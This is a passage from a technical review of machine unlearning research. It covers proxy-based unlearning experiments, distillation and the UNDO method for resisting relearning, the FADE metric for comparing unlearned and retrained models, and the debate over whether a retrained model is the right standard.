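In their main test, Dine and Furon trained a network to tell vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10 photographs and then made it forget the airplanes. The network used image features from the small version of DINOv2, a pre-trained vision model. They built the proxies by fitting Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions to those features. The best version fitted the retained and forgotten images of each class together and derived both proxies from that fit. They gave every method a tenth of the time needed for retraining.

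| Model | Airplanes classified as vehicles, % | KL from retrained model, airplanes | KL from retrained model, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100.0 | 5.0 | 0.49 |
| Retrained model | 59.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Proxies from one joint fit | 61.9 | 0.48 | 0.062 |
| Proxies from separate fits | 45.8 | 0.61 | 0.062 |
| Fine-tuning on retained images | 95.7 | 2.7 | 0.27 |
| SalUn (random labels, selected weights) | 0.8 | 7.0 | 0.60 |

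The retrained model's KL values compare it with other retrained models, so they show the variation between training runs. The proxies came much closer to the retrained model than the other methods did, but the remaining gap was larger than this variation. These values are also averages. With the joint fit, 41% of the airplanes still got predictions closer to the starting model's than to the retrained model's. The proxies' advantage was smaller on ResNet-18, which has less informative features.

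The condition on the retain proxy sometimes fails. Dine and Furon deliberately weakened the proxies, by fitting the retain proxy to a small part of its data or adding noise to the features, and the condition failed in many of these runs. It also failed in many ordinary runs on ResNet-18. The check caught nearly all the failures, but it cancelled unlearning in even more runs where the condition held. Adding noise to ResNet-18's features, however, made the condition hold every time. Dine and Furon suspect that the clean retain proxy was overconfident and that noise flattened its predictions.

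Another experiment kept the unlearning method fixed and changed only the quality of the proxies. It used datamodels, which predict a network's outputs from the set of images it trained on. Fitting them requires training many networks on different subsets of the images. Their predictions for training sets with and without the airplanes served as the two proxies. The table gives the KL divergence from the retrained model on the airplanes, for DINOv2 features with a linear classifier. The starting model's divergence was 5.46.

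| Networks behind the proxies | Scale of 1 | Largest safe scale |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on random halves of the data | 5.44 | 5.44 (scale 0.71) |
| All airplanes in or out, fully trained | 0.13 | 0.14 (scale 0.94) |
| All airplanes in or out, stopped at 80% accuracy | 2.69 | 0.33 (scale 2.38) |

At a scale of 1, stopping the networks early made the result about twenty times worse, mostly because the scale was too small. Networks stopped early make less confident predictions, so the difference between the proxies is too small, as in the example with m = 0.5. Raising the scale to 2.38 reversed most of the decline. The remaining gap, between 0.14 and 0.33, comes from errors that no single scale removes.

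Changing the scale did not help the proxies built from random halves. Each half contained about half of the airplanes, so none of those networks showed what a model trained without airplanes would predict. Amplification can often help when a reference has learned too little, but a reference that has seen the forget data may not contain the signal that needs amplifying.

Dine and Furon tested only classifiers. Their formulas also cover language models, with the preceding text as the input and the next token as the label, but the guarantee then applies to one token at a time, averaged over texts like those in the data. It may not hold for long answers, where the model depends on its own earlier words, or for the unusual prompts that someone trying to extract a fact will choose. The guarantee also covers only the model's outputs, not the information that remains in its weights.

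The check would be less useful for UCD than for their classifiers. UCD's initial proxy is trained only on the forget set, so a model trained on the retain set will almost always predict held-out retain text better. The pair would pass the check even if the supposedly clean model had also been trained on the forget set.

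## Matching a perfect reference: experiments with retrained models

When a method with an imperfect teacher fails, the teacher may be at fault. Researchers can rule this out by working with small models, which are practical to retrain, and using the retrained model as the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* and found that a model can copy a perfect teacher's behavior almost exactly while its weights keep much of what it was supposed to forget.

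### Two students of one teacher

Lee and colleagues used two settings and pre-trained all the models themselves. In the language setting, they trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and the Korean text was the forget set. In the arithmetic setting, they trained a 300-million-parameter model on ordinary English text mixed with equations and word problems, and the forget set was multiplication and division. For each setting, they also produced a retrained model, which was trained without the forget set.

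Two student models then learned to copy the retrained model's predictions: the starting model, which had already learned Korean or multiplication, and a randomly initialised network of the same design. Both minimised the KL divergence from the retrained model over the whole training mixture, including the forget set, so in the Korean experiment they were also trained to match how a model that had never learned Korean responds to Korean text. For both students, the divergence fell almost to zero.

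To measure what was left in the weights, Lee and colleagues trained both students and the retrained model on forget data for 500 steps and tracked their scores on held-out forget data. They repeated this at ten learning rates and took the best score at each point, so that a badly chosen rate couldn't make a model look resistant. The student built from the starting model recovered the forgotten ability much faster than the retrained model at every learning rate. The student built from random weights was about as slow as the retrained model.

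The comparison with the retrained model is essential because any model learns something from 500 steps of training. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy also rose on questions about other TOFU authors, whom it had never encountered. Someone who didn't know the model's history could have mistaken this for the return of forgotten knowledge.

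A tiny network with two weights, u and v, shows how models with the same outputs can relearn at different speeds. Its output for an input x is uvx, so if v is 0, the output is always 0, whatever the value of u. Starting from v = 0, we train the network to output 1 when x is 1, using a squared-error loss of ½(uvx − 1)² and a learning rate of 0.1. The first step changes v by 0.1 times u and leaves u unchanged. If u is 2, v becomes 0.2 and the output rises to 0.4. If u is 0.1, v becomes 0.01 and the output rises to only 0.001. Both networks gave identical outputs before training, but the first relearns faster because its u was already large.

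The starting model probably keeps something similar after it has learned to copy the retrained model. No output-based loss can detect this, because the loss is already near its minimum. NPO, UNDIAL, DUET and the distilled version of Divergence Decoding all train the starting model's weights through its outputs, so a more accurate reference alone would not solve this problem for them.

These models were small, though, and the forget set in the language setting was half of the training data. A few facts about one author might leave much less information in the model after unlearning. But *From Dormant to Deleted*, a 2025 study of image classifiers, found a similar effect when the forget set consisted of individual examples. After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten images was about 50%. Further training on the retain set alone brought it back to nearly 100%, while a retrained model stayed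 at 50%. Since the extra training included none of the forgotten images, the unlearned classifiers must have kept information about them.

### Distilling into a fresh network

The student with random weights relearned slowly, which suggests a remedy, but a company with a real model has no retrained model to use as the teacher. Lee and colleagues therefore used unlearned copies of the starting model as teachers, made with three different methods. The first combined gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The second, MaxEnt, pulls the model's predictions on forget text towards equal probabilities for all tokens. The third, RMU, scrambles the model's internal representations. They then trained a network with random weights to copy each teacher's predictions on the original training data.

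Only the unlearning step needs examples labelled as forget or retain, and these made up less than 0.01% of the training data. The rest can stay unlabelled because the teacher's predictions on Korean passages are already suppressed. Filtering the data before retraining would require labelling all of it.

Every student relearned more slowly than its teacher, and some were nearly as slow as the retrained model, even though none of the teachers had been trained to imitate a retrained model. MaxEnt, for example, raised the loss on Korean text from 3.5 to 12.4 nats per token, almost exactly the 12.5 from spreading probability evenly over the 256,000 tokens in the models' vocabulary.

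The teacher's quality still mattered. The starting model solved about 87% of the problems in both halves of the arithmetic test.

| Arithmetic model | Addition and subtraction, % (higher is better) | Multiplication and division, % (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| MaxEnt teacher | 80 | 1.3 |
| RMU teacher | 62 | 6.8 |

The student of the RMU teacher resisted relearning less well than the student of the MaxEnt teacher, though still much better than the RMU model itself. This is probably because the RMU teacher still solves one multiplication problem in fifteen and so passes on some multiplication to its student. Its full predictions may contain more information about multiplication than this score suggests, since the right answer can rank second or third. But the experiment had only three teachers, which differed in method as well as quality, so it can't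 show which of the two caused the difference.

### UNDO: damaging only part of the weights

Training a network from random weights costs about as much as pre-training it. To save some of that cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{damaged}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{unlearned}+\alpha\beta N$$

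where N is a set of random weights like those at the start of pre-training, α sets how much of the old weights to remove, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its old value and gains 6% of a random one. With both at 1, nothing of the old model remains. The undamaged unlearned model then serves as the teacher. Distillation stops when the damaged copy reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or after one pass through the pre-training data.

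More damage slowed relearning but made the repair take longer. In the language setting, even α = 0.2 helped noticeably, and resistance to relearning grew roughly linearly with compute. In the arithmetic setting, α had to reach about 0.55 before it made much difference. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the retrained model's resistance with 60% to 80% of the compute used for retraining.

That figure counts training steps, and a distillation step takes more compute than an ordinary one because the teacher must also process the text. By the usual rule of thumb, this adds about a third. For steps of equal size, UNDO would then use 80% to 107% of the compute needed for retraining, so most of the saving could disappear, though UNDO would still need less labelled data.

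Lee and colleagues also compared UNDO with UNDIAL and with two methods designed to resist relearning. On both language and arithmetic, UNDO offered a clearly better trade-off between retained performance and resistance to relearning.

The amount of noise mattered much less than α, and shrinking the weights without adding noise also worked. Shrinking alone erases nothing, because anyone could reverse it by multiplying the weights back up. The removal must therefore happen during the repair, when training rebuilds the retained abilities and probably overwrites much of what supported the others.

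For a more realistic test on WMDP, Lee and colleagues used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, with α = 0.25 and no noise. UNDO slowed relearning on both biology and cybersecurity, whether the teacher came from MaxEnt or RMU, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy by about 5 points on average. Its overall trade-off was only about as good as that of other methods, and the repair failed when they damaged the model more.

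| α | MMLU after repair, % |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55 |
| 0.25 | 49 |
| 0.35 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 25 |

Lee and colleagues blame too little training. They repaired the model with 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the amount used to pre-train it, whereas the small models at α = 0.6 had needed about 35% of their training data for language and 20% for arithmetic. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that a longer repair would work on a model of this size. WMDP also has no retrained model, so we can't tell how much of the relearning came from old knowledge and how much from the new training, the problem that Feng and colleagues describe.

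Lee, the first author, went further in a later personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, arguing that a network's abilities share the same weights, so removing one for good means rebuilding much of the network. Lee also argued that it may be impossible to withstand a determined attacker with unlearning that uses little compute. On this view, robust unlearning requires enough damage to the network, but that damage doesn't guarantee success. The experiments support this view for methods that train only on outputs. They don't rule out a way of changing the weights directly that uses less compute, and others are still looking for one. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), for example, repeatedly mixes a model's weights with random ones during unlearning.

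The essay also draws on subliminal learning to explain why a fresh network leaves the unwanted ability behind. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a trait from its teacher through text unrelated to the trait. Early experiments found this only when the two models had started from the same weights, so a student with different initial weights should not inherit the ability. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the models don't need to share initial weights, training data or even architecture. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed on part of a newly learned skill between copies of one base model, and in several experiments the effect was stronger when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its sampled text. UNDO's student also learns from probabilities and keeps some of its teacher's weights.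 Neither paper tested unlearning, and the slow relearning was still measured, but different initial weights no longer guarantee it.

### FADE: measuring the distance from a retrained model

Researchers more often use the retrained model to score unlearning than to guide it. TOFU's forget quality metric compares the unlearned model with the retrained one on a few fixed answers, and *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) showed how much the score depends on the wording of those answers. With TOFU's usual paraphrased answers, the base-10 logarithm of forget quality rose from −21 before unlearning to −5 after gradient ascent on the 1% task, so the method seemed to have made progress. With the original answers, the score after gradient ascent was −31, and in the paper's examples the model still recited those answers word for word.

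Their alternative, FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence), lets each model write its own answers and checks how likely the other model finds them:

$$\text{FADE}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_r}\left[\log\frac{p_r(y\mid x)}{p_u(y\mid x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_u}\left[\log\frac{p_u(y\mid x)}{p_r(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here p_r is the retrained model, p_u the unlearned one, x a question and y a whole answer. The two terms are the KL divergences in both directions, so FADE is zero only when each answer has the same probability under both models. Cho and colleagues estimated each term from 100 sampled answers per question. Retrained models differ slightly from one training run to the next, so the team treated the FADE between retrained models with different random seeds as the best achievable score.

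In the three-city example, the starting model's FADE from a retrained model that gives each city a probability of one third is 0.309 + 0.266, or about 0.58. Suppose unlearning cuts Karachi's probability to 0.01 and the other two cities keep their ratio, which gives Lima 0.724 and Oslo 0.266. FADE then rises to about 1.45. Unlearning has almost eliminated the right answer but moved the model further from the retrained model, partly because the retrained model still gives Karachi a probability of one third.

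Cho and colleagues found the same thing on TOFU with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They tested gradient ascent with and without retain training, NPO, DPO with refusals, and inverted hinge loss. None came close to the FADE score between retrained models. With NPO and DPO, FADE often levelled off far above that score, and with both versions of gradient ascent it kept rising during training. On the 10% task, the model trained with inverted hinge loss looked almost perfect by forget quality and kept its utility, but by FADE it was still far from the retrained model.

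One question from the 10% task was about the profession of an invented author's father. "A respected dermatologist in Taipei" was a likely answer under each of three retrained models, with log-probabilities between −0.9 and −1.9. Its log-probability fell to −21 under DPO, −30 under NPO and −2,112 under gradient ascent. The NPO model's most likely answers were rambling passages, some about hairdressers and electricians, and a retrained model gave them log-probabilities below −400.

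They then used the UnlearnCanvas benchmark to test four methods that remove an artist's style from an image generator. The benchmark's usual score is the share of images that a classifier does not label as being in the forgotten style.

| Model | Images not recognised as Monet, % | FADE, Monet | FADE, Picasso | FADE, Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 84.4 | 86.0 | 108.2 |
| Another retrained model | 100 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
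| EDiff | 99 | 334.7 | 341.5 | 327.8 |
| ESD | 100 | 180.9 | 176.3 | 209.4 |
| SalUn | 74 | 214.6 | 213.3 | 216.9 |
| SHS | 77 | 171.6 | 186.2 | 149.2 |

All four methods moved the model further from the retrained one, including the two that the classifier scored as nearly perfect. When asked for a Van Gogh, the retrained models consistently drew in the same wrong style, with wavy backgrounds in brown and blue. EDiff and ESD instead produced images with hardly any style, and an outsider could tell from this that something had been removed. The FADE values are less certain for images than for text, because Cho and colleagues had to approximate each image generator's probabilities from how well it removes noise.

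A high FADE value shows that two models differ, but not whether the difference matters. FADE adds up log-probabilities over a whole answer, so a model that refuses politely or rambles can get a very high score without revealing anything. In the three-city example, the starting model still names the right city two times in three, yet it has a better FADE than the unlearned model. FADE should therefore not replace a direct test of whether the model still reveals the forgotten fact.

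FADE also can't detect what remains in the weights. Lee and colleagues trained a starting model to copy the retrained one, and its predictions became almost identical to the retrained model's on both sets. Its FADE should therefore be close to zero, even though it relearned the forgotten material quickly.

### Is the retrained model the right standard?

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to use the word "unlearning" only when the retrained model is the standard. Under their definition, unlearning starts with an exact set of training examples to remove and must produce a model approximately indistinguishable from one trained without them. Because training is random, they compare the unlearned model with the range of models that retraining could produce, not with a single one.

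They ask anyone who claims to have unlearned something to name the reference model and explain where it came from. Ideally, it is a model retrained with matching settings. If that costs too much, it could be a model with only the relevant training stage repeated, a smaller retrained model or a checkpoint saved before training on the unwanted data began, as long as the paper explains what the substitute fails to capture. They also want tests of whether forgotten material returns after further training, again compared with the reference. These tests matter because Lee and colleagues' copied model would pass a comparison of outputs alone.

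By this standard, much of the field's work is not unlearning. Yoon and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppression, Who's Harry Potter as knowledge editing, refusal training as alignment, and ULD and UCD as output filters. TOFU and the privacy score in MUSE fit their definition, but WMDP does not, because it tests whether a capability has declined rather than whether the influence of particular training data is gone.

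The definition can also require a model to lose useful skills. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trained its model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission. A model that refuses to repeat that reasoning but keeps the general skill it gained from it would fail the test, unless a retrained model would also have that skill. If the retrained model would lack the skill, a method designed to protect it would work against the goal of unlearning.

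For some methods, the standard may be out of reach. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, studied methods that use only gradients from the forget set, such as gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO without retain training. They proved for a linear model with more weights than it needs that the outcome depends on the order of earlier training. Take two such models that learned the same datasets in different orders and so have slightly different weights, with a difference of Δ₀. Each step of gradient ascent on k forget examples adds (2η/k)Xᵀ(Xθ − y) to the weights θ, where X holds the inputs, y the answers and η is the step size. The answers cancel when one model is subtracted from the other, so after t steps the difference is

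$$\Delta_t=\left(I+\frac{2\eta}{k}X^{\top}X\right)^{t}\Delta_0$$

where I is the identity matrix. In a direction where the second matrix has an eigenvalue of 0.1, the gap grows by 10% per step and is 117 times as large after 50 steps. The two models can't both stay close to one retrained model.

Yu and colleagues then tested language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained four versions of each model on the same four datasets, one of which taught it to refuse unsafe requests. The versions differed only in whether that dataset came first, second, third or last. Without it, the other three datasets are in the same order, so all four versions share one retrained model. The researchers then tried to make each version unlearn the refusals. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, NPO lowered the refusals' average log-probability by 2.2, 2.2 and 3.4 nats in the versions that had learned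 them first, second and third, but by only 0.7 nats in the version that had learned them last.

NPO's reference, a frozen copy of each version, therefore did not cancel out the effect of training history. But Yu and colleagues compared the versions only with one another, not with the retrained model, so the experiment doesn't show how large a tolerance would let them all pass. Their proof also doesn't cover methods that train on retain data, as most of the successful methods on TOFU do.

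Others object that the retrained model is the wrong goal even when it is achievable. It may give a made-up answer where a refusal would be safer, and it may still have learned the forgotten fact from another document. Yoon and colleagues accept both points but reply that a model should be allowed to use what it learned from permitted data. They argue that requiring it to withhold that information is a policy, which needs a different name and test.

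Lee and colleagues aim instead to remove an unwanted capability. Their forget set gives examples of that capability and doesn't have to come from the training data. They judge success by how little of the capability further training can bring out and by whether the model keeps its other abilities. A model retrained without certain documents might still be able to help with a weapon because it had pieced the knowledge together from ordinary textbooks. An unlearning method that matched this retrained model exactly would satisfy a request to delete the documents but would not make the unlearned model safe.
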